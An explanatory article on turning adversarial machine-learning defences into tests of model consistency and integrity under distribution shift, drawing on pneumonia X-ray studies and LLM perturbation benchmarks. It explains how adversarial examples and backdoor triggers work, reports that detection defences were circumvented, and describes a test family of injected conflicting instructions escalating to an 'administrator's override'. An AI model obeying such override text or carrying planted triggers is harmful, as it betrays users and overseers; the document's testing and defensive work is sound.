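# Using adversarial machine-learning defences to test model integrity and consistency under distribution shift

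## What is being tested, and what counts as a defence

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning models and defences against them. An attacker might add faint noise to a photograph so that a classifier mislabels it, or insert altered examples into the training data. A defence is a method meant to keep the model's outputs correct under attack or to detect the attack. Researchers have developed many defences, and most contain a component that testers can use even when there is no attacker, such as a procedure for finding harmful alterations or a score for how unusual an input looks.

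Adversarial defences can only partly show whether a model is sound on data unlike its training data. They can test some of its properties, and each test supports a limited conclusion, for instance that a search found no alteration of a certain size that changed the answer on the inputs tested, or that the deployed model still gives the replies recorded for the approved one. Neither conclusion shows that the model will be accurate in a new setting.

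### Three questions about one scan

Suppose a hospital wants to use another hospital's classifier, which reads chest X-rays for pneumonia. Its staff could ask whether the classifier's answers are right, whether an answer stays the same when something irrelevant changes (such as a slight rise in brightness), or whether this is still the model that somebody approved.

Checking whether the answers are right requires scans from the second hospital with correct diagnoses. This is out-of-distribution evaluation, which means measuring a model on data from a different distribution than its training data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues did this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), using 158,323 radiographs from three American hospital systems. They scored models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random scan with pneumonia above a random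 scan without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). A network trained on pooled scans from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) scored 0.931 on new scans from those two places and 0.815 on scans from Indiana.

Part of the higher figure had little to do with reading lungs. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai scans and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so a rule that sorted scans by hospital alone reached 0.861. A network could also identify which of the two hospitals a scan came from, using only the image, more than 99.9% of the time. The pooled model scored only 0.805 and 0.733 when each hospital's scans were tested separately.

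Later work mostly also finds that models do worse on external data, though the size of the drop varies widely. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, AUC fell by an average of 0.12 on external data. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2025 systematic review, found worse external results in all six of its studies. One model's specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears) fell from 94% to 70% on a group of older trauma patients, while another model's accuracy fell only from 92.3% to 91.1%. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) cites a larger review of 86 radiology algorithms, 81% of which were less accurate on external data.

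Consistency means giving the same answer to inputs constructed to have the same right answer. It is easier to check because the tester doesn't need to know the right answer. The tester alters each scan in a way that could not matter to a radiologist and measures the flip rate, which is the share of answers that change. A consistent model can still be useless. In the Indiana data, 39 of 3,807 scans showed pneumonia, so a program that answered "no pneumonia" to every scan would have a flip rate of zero and be 99% accurate, but would miss all 39 cases.

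Model integrity is the property that the model being served is the approved one, unmodified and free of planted behaviour. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) uses the word more broadly in its taxonomy of attacks, where any deliberate interference that makes predictions serve an adversary's purpose is an integrity violation, even if only the inputs are altered. In the narrower sense, a model can fail on integrity and pass every other test. For example, a backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a small patch in one corner, so it doesn't lower accuracy on ordinary test scans, which have no patch. An exact copy of the approved model has integrity but may still do badly at the second hospital. A tester who has the model file can compare it directly with the approved file, but one who can only send the model scans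 needs fingerprint queries, which are inputs whose answers are likely to change if anyone has modified the model.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

A perturbation is a deliberate alteration of an input: added noise, changed pixels, a rewording. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose, usually slightly, so that the model gets it wrong. "Slightly" needs a number. That number is the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), the largest change the tester allows in a stated norm. A norm is a rule for turning many small changes into a single size. Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Data*, write the definition as

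x′ = x + δ, with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x),

where x is the original input, δ the perturbation, f(x) the model's answer, and p the choice of norm.

"Robust at ε = 0.5" means very little unless the norm and the brightness scale are known. Suppose a grey image has 224 by 224 pixels, with brightness stored in steps from 0 to 255 and full brightness scaled to 1. The maximum norm (ℓ∞) measures only the largest change to any one pixel, so a budget of 2/255 allows all 50,176 pixels to change by up to two steps at once. A pixel at 120 could then take any value from 118 to 122. The Euclidean norm (ℓ2) is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Changing every pixel by two steps gives an ℓ2 norm of about 1.76, more than three times a budget of 0.5, but that same budget would allow a single pixel to change by 127 steps, about half way from black to white.

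Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an early argument for where to set ε. An 8-bit image discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should give the same answer when every pixel changes by less than that. Their best-known demonstration used ε = 0.007, which was about the size of the image's smallest bit in their network's units. The network labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered version "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although a human sees no difference between them. *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists, reprints this example.

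Goodfellow and colleagues used arithmetic to explain how such small changes to an image can have such a large effect. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of the image's 50,176 pixels, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. If each pixel moves by a single step, 1/255, in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by 50,176 × 0.01 / 255, or about 1.97. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel and the score typically shifts by about 0.009, which is 224 times less. Real networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues found that the same method, with the gradient of the model's error in place of the weights, reliably made them fail. Testing a model with random noise is therefore very different from testing it with adversarial noise of the same size.

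The formula compares the model's new answer with its old answer, not with the correct diagnosis. If the model misread the original scan, a changed answer might be an improvement. The formula therefore detects inconsistency, which is evidence of error only where the first answer was right and the alteration did not change the correct diagnosis.

### The families of defence, and the test inside each

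Adversarial training shows most plainly how a defence contains a test. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed it as one problem: choose the model parameters θ that minimise

E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where y is the right answer, L measures how wrong the model is, S is the set of allowed perturbations, and E averages over the data. The inner maximum is an attack on the current model. The outer minimum is training against that attack. A tester keeps the inner half, leaves the parameters alone, and reads off how bad things get.

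The other families come apart in a similar way:

- Adversarial training trains a model on worst-case altered inputs so that it learns to resist them, and its search for those inputs, run against a finished model, measures accuracy on the worst alterations found.
- Input transformation cleans or coarsens an input before the model sees it, for example by reducing the number of colours. A tester can compare the answers with and without this step and treat disagreement as a warning.
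- Detection scores each input for signs of attack or strangeness, which gives a running count of odd inputs once the model is in use.
- Randomised smoothing takes the most common answer over many copies of an input with random noise added. It can supply a certificate, here a proof that the prediction cannot change for any perturbation below a stated ℓ2 size. The certificate covers the smoothed model and says nothing about the bare one.
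- Backdoor detection tries to reconstruct a hidden trigger, or inspects the model for traces of one, and so works as an integrity check before deployment.

Some of these families are better established as defences than others. NIST names adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification (mathematically proving properties of the network, which scales poorly to large models) as the classes that have held up. Detection has a worse record. NIST reports that Carlini and Wagner got past ten detection methods, and that Tramèr and colleagues later circumvented 13 published defences with attacks designed for each.

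How much the poor record of these defences matters depends on what is being tested. The people who broke them knew how they worked and planned around them. Nobody designs a new X-ray machine to evade a detector, so a detector that a determined attacker can evade may still detect the change of machine. If the concern is tampering, there is an opponent, and the poor record fully applies.

### Kinds of distribution shift

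A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. If X is the input and Y is the right answer, their joint distribution factors in two ways, P(X,Y) = P(Y|X)P(X) = P(X|Y)P(Y). *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that models what students know, classifies shifts by which factor changes.

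In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the relation between input and right answer, P(Y|X), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. In label shift, the mix of right answers, P(Y), changes, but each class looks the same as before. For example, pneumonia may be rarer at a second hospital but look the same on X-rays. In concept shift, P(Y|X) changes, so the same input has a different right answer. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) describes health centres that use slightly different grading scales, so the same scan would get different labels.

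Real moves between hospitals combine these kinds of shift. In the data of Zech and colleagues, the sites differed in pneumonia rate and in patients' average age (63 at Mount Sinai, 47 at the NIH). Human curators labelled the Indiana scans from the written reports, while software labelled the Mount Sinai and NIH scans. We therefore can't tell from the fall from 0.931 to 0.815 alone which difference caused it. To isolate one, the team built training sets that varied only in how pneumonia cases were divided between Mount Sinai and the NIH. When the two hospitals had equal rates, the model did about as well in Indiana as it did on scans from the training hospitals. When the rates differed tenfold, its score at the training hospitals rose, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana.

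Some papers, including *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), use "label shift" for the arrival of classes the model has never seen, but "semantic shift" is a clearer name for that. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that concept shift, under its usual definition, is ill-defined where the new inputs fall outside the range of the old ones. For example, if the training data contained no children's scans, there is no earlier relation between children's scans and diagnoses to compare with the new one.

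An alteration that preserves the right answer changes only X, so a test built from such alterations imitates covariate shift. Brightening or blurring scans therefore will not reveal that the second hospital grades disease differently.

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) also distinguish shifts by origin. Natural shifts occur in unmodified data, such as photographs collected in a different way or place. Synthetic shifts come from modifying existing data with blur, noise, artificial fog or adversarial perturbations. Synthetic shifts are convenient because the tester can define them exactly, apply them to any image and reuse the original label, but natural shifts are what the model will face in practice. Whether doing well on synthetic shifts predicts doing well on natural ones is an empirical question. Taori and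 colleagues judge this by effective robustness, which is accuracy on shifted data beyond what the model's accuracy on unshifted data predicts.

### Why an adversarial example is itself a shift

Replacing each scan drawn from the original distribution with its worst version inside the budget produces inputs with a different P(X) and, if the alterations were fair, the same right answers. That is a covariate shift, and Yang and colleagues list adversarial examples under that heading, next to changes of domain and style. Karunanayake and colleagues place them closest of all to the training data, because the changes are too small to see. *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) calls them perhaps the most extreme form of the problem. Both descriptions can be right, because the pixel changes are tiny but do enormous damage for their size.

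Karunanayake and colleagues hold that malicious intent sets adversarial examples apart from other covariate shifts. That distinction works for security but less well for testing, where the person generating the examples means no harm. A more important difference is that someone searched for these inputs using the model itself. The worst alterations therefore change when the model is retrained, while the scans at the second hospital stay the same. A score of 40% breakable means that 40 in 100 scans have some alteration within budget that makes the model's answer wrong. It doesn't measure how often staff will encounter a scan altered in that way, and Goodfellow and colleagues described such inputs as unlikely to occur naturally.

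Some test sets fall between the two. Taori and colleagues class ImageNet-A as natural because its photographs are unmodified, but its makers kept only photographs that a ResNet-50 network got wrong. Conversely, real attackers sometimes modify inputs without optimising the changes. NIST reports a study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages in which 100 of 4,600 uncertain cases proved to be adversarial, and the attackers had only cropped, masked or blurred images. It therefore helps to ask whether anyone modified a test set's inputs, and whether anyone picked them because a model fails on them. If they were picked that way, the failure rate does not estimate how often the model will fail in use.

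## Choosing and auditing the alterations

Before running any model, a tester should write down how each alteration ought to affect the right answer. Some alterations should leave it unchanged, such as slightly brightening an X-ray, which still shows the same lungs. Others, such as changing the numbers in a word problem, should change the answer in a way the tester can work out in advance. Without this list, a tester can easily dismiss an awkward failure afterwards by deciding that the question was unfair.

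*Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (Barker, Lakha and colleagues, 2026) lists ways to alter arithmetic word problems. Rewording a problem, converting its units or adding irrelevant facts should not affect the answer. Changing the numbers, changing a relation ("a third as many" in place of "half as many"), asking about a different quantity or merging two problems requires a new answer.

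Very similar edits can have opposite effects on the right answer. *LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) altered multiple-choice tests by replacing one option with "None of These". Replacing a wrong option left the right answer unchanged, but replacing the right option made "None of These" the right answer.

In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks with software tools. Some of the team's edits removed a figure that the task needed. The correct final result stayed the same, but the agent now had to ask for the missing figure, so the team changed the marking scheme to require that. A separate language model then checked that each edit changed only one source of information, kept the goal and left at least one way to succeed.

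### What each kind of alteration offers

| Alteration | What it imitates | Cost | In its favour | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Sensor noise, typing slips | Little beyond rerunning the model | Easy to repeat exactly | Rarely hits the worst case |
| Common corruptions | Blur, fog, frost, compression | Many copies of every input | Resemble conditions in use, and are the same for every model | Cover only what somebody thought of |
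| Worst-case search within a budget | An attacker | Many model runs per input | Finds failures that random changes miss | The budget may allow changes to the right answer |
| Rewording | Different people asking the same thing | A language model's time, plus checking | Close to ordinary use | Rewordings can be wrong |
| Changed numbers | New cases of a familiar problem | A formula for each problem, plus checking | A memorised answer no longer works | Needs an answer that can be recalculated |

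The usual set of common corruptions for photographs is ImageNet-C, which comes from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). It applies 75 corruptions, 15 types at five levels each, to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each corruption takes little computing to apply, but 19 types at five levels each, as in some later work, turn 50,000 photographs into 4.75 million. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) used random samples of 100,000 to keep the computing manageable.

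Worst-case search assumes that every change within the budget preserves the right answer. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that this can be false. They tried to turn one digit into another in MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits, without exceeding budgets then in common use. When each pixel could change by up to 0.3 of the brightness range, their automated method changed the digit people saw in 21% of cases. With a limit of 0.4, alterations made by hand changed it in 88% of cases.

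One of the tested models was certified at the 0.4 budget for 87% of test images, meaning that no allowed change could alter its answer on those images. It agreed with people on only 12% of the handmade images, because its answer stayed the same when the digit changed. People's readings of the images do not depend on any model, so a newer model would not make the 0.4 budget safe.

Rewording questions by hand is not feasible on a large scale, so *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) used GPT-4o mini to write five versions of each of nearly 54,000 questions. Such rewordings may be a gentle test, though. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of alteration on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The most harmful word-level change (typos, extra spaces and the like) lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 percentage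 points, while the most harmful rewording lowered it by 0.4. For GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, the drops were 9.3 and 5.7 points.

Romanou and colleagues offer two explanations: models may really cope well with rewording, or a language model may write tidier, more uniform questions than people do. A tester interested in how real users phrase things should therefore include some rewordings written by people. The choice of alteration also affects which model looks best. A single alteration changed the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases.

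### Setting severity with a ladder

A severity ladder applies the same alteration at several strengths, which shows where a model starts to fail. Kodavali and Singh used a simple one, with typing errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of a question's words.

The severity of an alteration has to stay below the point where the input no longer contains enough information for the right answer. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out level 5 of ImageNet-C because the corruption often hides the object. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) sets the limit by experiment. About 2,000 people tried to recognise cars in photographs altered in eight ways, including frost, blur and noise. The study scored visible damage from 0 (none) towards 1 and estimated how much people could tolerate.

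For frost, the limit was 0.84 for testing whether the model stays as accurate as before, which requires correct labels, and 0.91 for testing only whether it keeps the same answers, which doesn't require labels. Because the limits describe people rather than a particular model, they also apply to newer models, but each new task needs its own experiment.

Testers should also measure how severe each alteration actually is, because a language model asked for a drastic rewording may produce a mild one. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) mostly graded alterations by the share of the text that had changed, so a version requested at level 3 but measured at level 2 counted as level 2.

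The size of a change to the text does not show how much harder it makes the task. In one agent that Xu and colleagues examined closely, rewriting a tool's description reduced success about four times as much as adding or removing a tool. The rewritten description was false but caused no error message, so the agent had no sign that anything was wrong. Romanou and colleagues found that accuracy fell fairly steadily as they added typos, but not as they added spaces or line breaks. Five levels of extra spaces are therefore a poor scale of difficulty.

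In *INCONVENIENT*, Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues (2026) altered training data rather than inputs, choosing unrepresentative samples that exaggerated, weakened or reversed the link between a feature and the outcome. They discarded levels of alteration that did no more damage than ones they already had, and samples that lowered performance by less than 0.1 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This makes the benchmark more demanding, but the average damage on the remaining samples can't be used to estimate how often unrepresentative data do harm.

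### Seven families on the same problems

Golsefid's August 2026 study shows why it helps to run several ladders side by side. It generated 5,673 altered versions of 100 school arithmetic problems and kept the 4,473 that passed automatic checks. Six families of alteration should leave the answer unchanged: rewording, typing errors, new layout, irrelevant sentences, extra padding on the same topic, and conflicting instructions. A seventh makes the problem unanswerable, so the model should refuse or point out the fault.

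Golsefid defined a model's collapse point as the lowest level at which its accuracy falls below 80% of its accuracy on the original problems. The two stronger models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, never collapsed under the first five families. GPT-4o mini collapsed at level 1 when the problem contained irrelevant sentences and at level 3 under padding, and the small phi4-mini collapsed at level 2 under typing errors.

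All four models failed when given conflicting instructions, with GPT-4o mini failing at level 2, phi4-mini at level 4 and the two stronger models at level 5. The mildest instructions were worded as suggestions ("perhaps", "consider") and the strongest as an administrator's override. It is debatable whether all of these are failures, because a model that obeys its user's latest instruction has arguably behaved correctly. The tester therefore needs to decide beforehand whose instructions the model should follow.

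The three larger models recognised impossible premises only 7–8% of the time, and phi4-mini did so 47% of the time. Otherwise they mostly did the arithmetic and returned a number. The prompt had asked for a final number, which may have encouraged this, but that is a weak explanation because the same models handled 92–95% of problems with missing information correctly. GPT-4o mini, one of the models under test, scored the responses to unanswerable problems, and Golsefid notes that nobody had checked its judgements against human ones.

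The pooled results are partly misleading because the levels don't always measure the strength of an alteration. For unanswerable problems, the levels are five different faults, with missing information at level 1 and impossible premises at level 5. Across all families, o4-mini fell from 98% on the original problems to 65% at level 5, but much of that fall reflects the kind of fault rather than its strength, so each family needs its own curve.

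None of these four models was among the leading ones by August 2026. Xu and colleagues tested ten newer models, although on different tasks, and all ten did worse when information was missing, redundant or incorrect. On tasks from banking, consulting and law, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 85.5 to 80.6 and Claude Opus 5's from 81.0 to 68.2. That set had only 25 original tasks, so small differences between models mean little.

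### When the right answer should change

A model that has memorised a benchmark can pass every test in which the answer stays the same. Changing the numbers in a question so that the answer also changes prevents this, provided the tester can calculate the new answer. Barker and colleagues automated this method in June 2026.

In one example, Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May. A language model first turns the problem into a formula, 48 + 48/2, and a program checks that the formula gives the known answer, 72. The language model then proposes new values that suit the story, such as 30 for the April sales and 5 for the divisor, and the program calculates the new answer, 30 + 30/5 = 36. Finally, the language model lists the exact phrases to replace, and ordinary code replaces them, so that "half as many" becomes "a fifth as many".

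The last step is easy to get wrong. If a problem says twice that a chair holds two people and the program updates only the first mention, the text no longer matches the stored answer. After all their checks, Barker and colleagues kept 732 of 1,885 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. They kept 94% of the problems from MAWPS and 96% from MultiArith, two sets of simpler problems. Generating the GSM8K versions took about 51 hours on a small workstation.

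On the altered GSM8K problems, GPT-OSS 120B scored 87.8%, DeepSeek-R1 70B 80.6% and Gemma 4 31B 74.2%. Every model scored above 96% on the simpler sets. Barker and colleagues report the GSM8K results as drops of 12, 19 and 26 points from 100%, because they used only the 1,885 problems that GPT-OSS had originally answered correctly. The other two models had not answered all of these correctly. DeepSeek-R1 got 1,659 of the 2,000 original problems right, so it must have failed at least 226 of the 1,885 before they were altered. Some of its 19-point drop may therefore come from problems it had already got wrong.

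GPT-OSS did score 100% on the original problems, but some of those answers may have been lucky. Rerunning it on the unaltered problems would show how many. Luck probably doesn't explain the whole 12-point drop, since scores fell by only 1.2 and 0 points on the simpler sets, where problems were selected the same way. Some faulty problems may also have passed the automatic checks.

### Auditing the rewordings

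Fluent rewordings often change a question's meaning. *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026) reports a hand check of 50 reworded questions from each of three language models. GPT-OSS 20B kept the meaning in 96% of cases, Qwen3 4B in 78% and Gemma 3 27B in 62%, although at least 94% of each model's questions read fluently.

A language model can check the alterations more cheaply. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) had GPT-5.4 rate sampled pairs of original and altered text from 1 (meaning broken) to 5 (identical meaning), and the pairs with typos averaged 4.94. Romanou and colleagues combined a language-model judge with three expert annotators for the riskiest alterations, and found that 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the crucial information.

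Thomas and Thomas (2026), in *FormInv*, proposed a different audit in May 2026, which uses the answers of the models under test. It works as follows:

1. Give several models the original statement and its rewordings.
2. Find rewordings that most of the models fail even though they pass the original. The threshold is six of nine models, or three of four.
3. Treat those rewordings as suspect, inspect them, and recalculate the scores without the faulty ones.

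One original statement was that if a number divides two others, it also divides their sum. GPT-4o reworded this as the claim that a number divides a sum "exactly when" it divides each part. That is false, because 2 divides 1 + 1 but doesn't divide 1. The benchmark marked models wrong when they correctly called the new statement false.

This error was common among rewordings that changed a logical connective such as "if". Two people checked 15 of these and found seven (47%) wrong, all of which the audit had flagged. Removing those seven cut the apparent failure rate for this kind of rewording from 22% to about 11%. Because only 15 were checked, the true share of faulty rewordings could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 75%.

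Thomas and Thomas then applied the audit to MathCheck, a published benchmark, using four models. It flagged 4 of 129 groups of questions, and removing them changed the ranking:

| Model | Consistently correct, all 129 groups | After removing 4 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 95.3% (1st) | 98.4% (1st) |
| GPT-4o | 94.6% (2nd) | 95.2% (4th) |
| Claude Haiku | 93.8% (3rd) | 96.8% (2nd) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 93.0% (4th) | 96.0% (3rd) |

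These percentages correspond to 123, 122, 121 and 120 groups before the removal. Afterwards GPT-4o had 119 and the other models' counts were unchanged, so the new ranking depends on three groups that only GPT-4o had answered as expected. Thomas and Thomas conclude that faulty questions had inflated its score, but those questions may have been answerable and GPT-4o better at them. The audit can't distinguish these cases, and its rule penalises any model that is right when most others are wrong.

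The audit could also discard an error that all the models share. The fourth flagged question changed "0.5 hours" a day to "30 minutes" a day, and all four models multiplied by 30 without converting the units. Thomas and Thomas class the rewording as faulty. But unless it also dropped the unit of the hourly rate, the question was fair, and the audit removed evidence of a real weakness. Different models tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

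The audit also missed four faulty rewordings, which Thomas and Thomas found by reading MathCheck questions themselves. In one, "four times as old" had become "four times more than", which strictly means five times as old. The models gave the expected answer anyway, so their answers did not reveal the error. The audit did better on errors that Thomas and Thomas planted, catching all eight that reversed the truth of a statement and flagging none of the correct rewordings.

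The audit is a cheap way to decide which questions a person should read first, at under $10 per run. A tester should read the flagged questions and a random sample of the others, rather than delete everything the audit flags. The tester should then publish the scores both with and without the removed questions.

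## Measuring whether a model's answers stay the same

### From an attack detector to a consistency score

Using a set of fair alterations, a tester can run the model on each original and its altered copy and measure how much the answers change. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) used this kind of measurement to detect adversarial images. They gave a classifier each image twice, once unchanged and once simplified, with fewer colours or with fine detail smoothed away. Simplifying ("squeezing") an image tends to destroy faint adversarial noise but leaves the object recognisable, so the two predictions should nearly match on an ordinary image and differ sharply on an attacked one.

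The classifier gives each image a probability for every class. If p is the list of probabilities for the original and q the list for the squeezed copy, the score is the L1 distance between them:

score = |p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + … + |pₖ − qₖ|

It is 0 when the lists are identical and 2 when the model is certain of one class before squeezing and certain of a different class afterwards.

Suppose an X-ray classifier chooses between "healthy", "pneumonia" and "other disease". It gives a scan the probabilities (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) and its squeezed copy (0.40, 0.50, 0.10). The score is 0.30 + 0.30 + 0 = 0.60, and the answer changes from "healthy" to "pneumonia". For another scan, the probabilities go from (0.95, 0.03, 0.02) to (0.65, 0.20, 0.15). The score is again 0.30 + 0.17 + 0.13 = 0.60, but the answer is still "healthy", so a flip rate would count only the first scan.

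Xu and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that at most 5% of ordinary images exceeded it. The detector then caught 98% of successful attacks on handwritten digits and about 85% on two sets of photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The attacks in these tests were designed without regard to the squeezing step.

A tester can measure how much squeezing changes a model's predictions by averaging the score over ordinary test images, without attacks or a threshold. A follow-up note, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), reports that the detector wrongly flagged 20% of ordinary images for a CIFAR-10 model that was only 78.3% accurate, compared with 1.7% for a digit classifier. The note attributes the higher rate to the CIFAR-10 model's unstable predictions on ordinary images. The instability that causes these false alarms is what a consistency test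 is meant to detect.

Squeezing, like any other alteration, has to be fair. Smoothing lowered one CIFAR-10 model's accuracy from 94.8% to 89.3%, probably because it removes detail that the model needs in such tiny photographs. The detector also took the highest score from several kinds of squeezing. That maximum can rise but never fall as a tester adds more kinds, so it is better to average the scores for each kind separately.

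A model's probabilities are worth using when they are available. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) ran simulations in which distances between probability lists reliably detected moderate effects that flip rates almost always missed. They also swapped the gendered words in 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses. Changing the words from male to female consistently moved Qwen3-32B's probabilities away from "professor", but the flip rate was only 0.7 percentage points higher than under harmless rewording. But their measures, which are related to the L1 distance, don't suit long free-form answers, and probabilities aren't available for some commercial models, including Claude.

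### Consistency across several rewordings

Text tests often have several rewordings of each question but only a record of which answers were right. For this case, Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024) proposed paraphrastic consistency, P_C, in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* It is the probability that a model gets two rewordings of the same question both right or both wrong.

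Let θ be the model's accuracy within one set of rewordings. Two rewordings drawn from the set are both right with probability θ² and both wrong with probability (1 − θ)². These add up to 1 − 2θ(1 − θ), and averaging over all the questions gives

P_C = 1 − 2E[θ(1 − θ)].

The quantity θ(1 − θ) is the variance of a right-or-wrong result within one set, so P_C falls as wording causes more of the variation in the model's results. Three models with the same 80% accuracy on five questions can have very different values:

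| θ for the five questions | Average of θ(1 − θ) | P_C | Share of variation due to wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.68 | 100% |
| 1, 1, 1, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.096 | 0.808 | 60% |

The first model can answer four of the questions but fails the fifth under every wording. The second can fail any of the questions under some wordings. In the third case, two questions contribute 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 each and the others contribute nothing, so the average is 0.48 / 5 = 0.096 and P_C is 1 − 2 × 0.096 = 0.808. The minimum P_C for accuracy A is 1 − 2A(1 − A), so a model with 80% accuracy cannot score below 0.68. P_C is therefore hard to interpret without the accuracy.

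Srikanth and colleagues estimated P_C from 7,782 rewordings that people had written for 1,000 commonsense reasoning problems. The models are now old, but two results still help in interpreting P_C. RoBERTa, an early language model, had 84.6% accuracy and a P_C of 0.90 on one of the four problem sets. The minimum P_C at that accuracy is 0.74, and by the formula, about 38% of the variation in RoBERTa's results is due to wording. On another set, a much simpler model based only on which words and short phrases appeared had a P_C of 1.00 but an accuracy of just 52%, where guessing gives 50%.

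RoBERTa was also more consistent on machine-written rewordings than on human ones in three of the four sets. This fits one explanation Romanou and colleagues give for the mild effect of rewording, which is that language models write tidier questions than people do.

The formula overstates consistency when there are few rewordings, because it counts each rewording as agreeing with itself. If a model gets four of five rewordings right, the formula gives 0.68, but only 6 of the 10 pairs of different rewordings agree, which is 0.60. The formula also considers only whether each answer is correct. That was enough in this study because the problems had only two possible answers, so any two wrong answers to a problem were the same. On open questions, a model could give a different wrong answer to every rewording and still score 1.00, so the tester should compare the answers themselves as well as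 their correctness.

### Steady accuracy, changing answers

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) show in *Same Question, Different Answers* how much an accuracy score can leave out. They tested 13 models, from the tiny Qwen3 0.6B to GPT-4.1, on two factual benchmarks (SimpleQA and TruthfulQA) and two mathematical ones (GSM8K and MATH-500). All 13 are well behind the leading models of late 2026.

GPT-4.1 mini wrote the rewordings, and the team discarded any that shared at least 80% of their words with the original. GPT-4.1 mini then judged whether each remaining rewording asked for the same information, and a second language model checked that the original and the rewording implied each other. Five people reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed with these automatic checks in 92–98% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

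Average accuracy on the rewordings was mostly within 5 percentage points of accuracy on the originals, and the largest gap was 7.3 points. Results on individual questions varied much more. For up to 23% of questions, the result on the original wording differed from the most common result across the set, and up to 47% of sets contained conflicting results.

On the factual benchmarks, an answer could be correct, wrong or "not attempted", so some of that 23% comes from answers that changed between wrong and not attempted. Qwen3 1.7B had a 23% mismatch on TruthfulQA with no change in accuracy. The published rates imply that it answered 65 of the 385 original questions correctly. After rewording, it no longer answered 22 of those correctly, but it did answer 22 others correctly. Another 45 questions moved between a wrong answer and no answer, so correctness changed for about 11% of questions.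 On MATH-500, which has no "not attempted" category, all of Qwen3 0.6B's 23% mismatch came from changes in correctness.

The figure of 47% depends on how many rewordings each question has, because a single differing result makes the whole set count as inconsistent. If each of eight rewordings had an independent 5% chance of changing the result, about 34% of sets would be inconsistent. This figure therefore can't be compared directly between studies that use different numbers of rewordings.

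Faulty rewordings also inflate the results, especially for good models. When Faghih and colleagues also required GPT-5 to approve the GSM8K rewordings, mismatch fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1 mini, but rose slightly for Qwen3 0.6B, from 17.7% to 18.8%. The stricter check therefore removed about a third of GPT-4.1's apparent instability and about half of GPT-4.1 mini's. The researchers conclude that their findings do not depend on how strict the checks are, which holds for the weaker models but not for these two.

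Larger models were generally more consistent. Extended reasoning helped on some benchmarks but not others. For Qwen3 32B, it cut mismatch from 13.7% to 9.5% on TruthfulQA but raised it from 15.0% to 20.5% on SimpleQA.

### Counting flips among answers that were right

An overall flip rate can make a model that knows very little look dependable. On SimpleQA, Qwen2.5 7B had the lowest mismatch of the 13 models, 1.8% against 13.9% for GPT-4.1, because it did not attempt 97% of the questions. When the questions were reworded, it lost two of its five right answers (40%), while GPT-4.1 lost 11.3% of its right answers. GPT-4.1 is therefore better at keeping correct answers when the wording changes, although two out of five is weak evidence. The true rate for Qwen2.5 could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 85%, so testers should report counts along with percentages.

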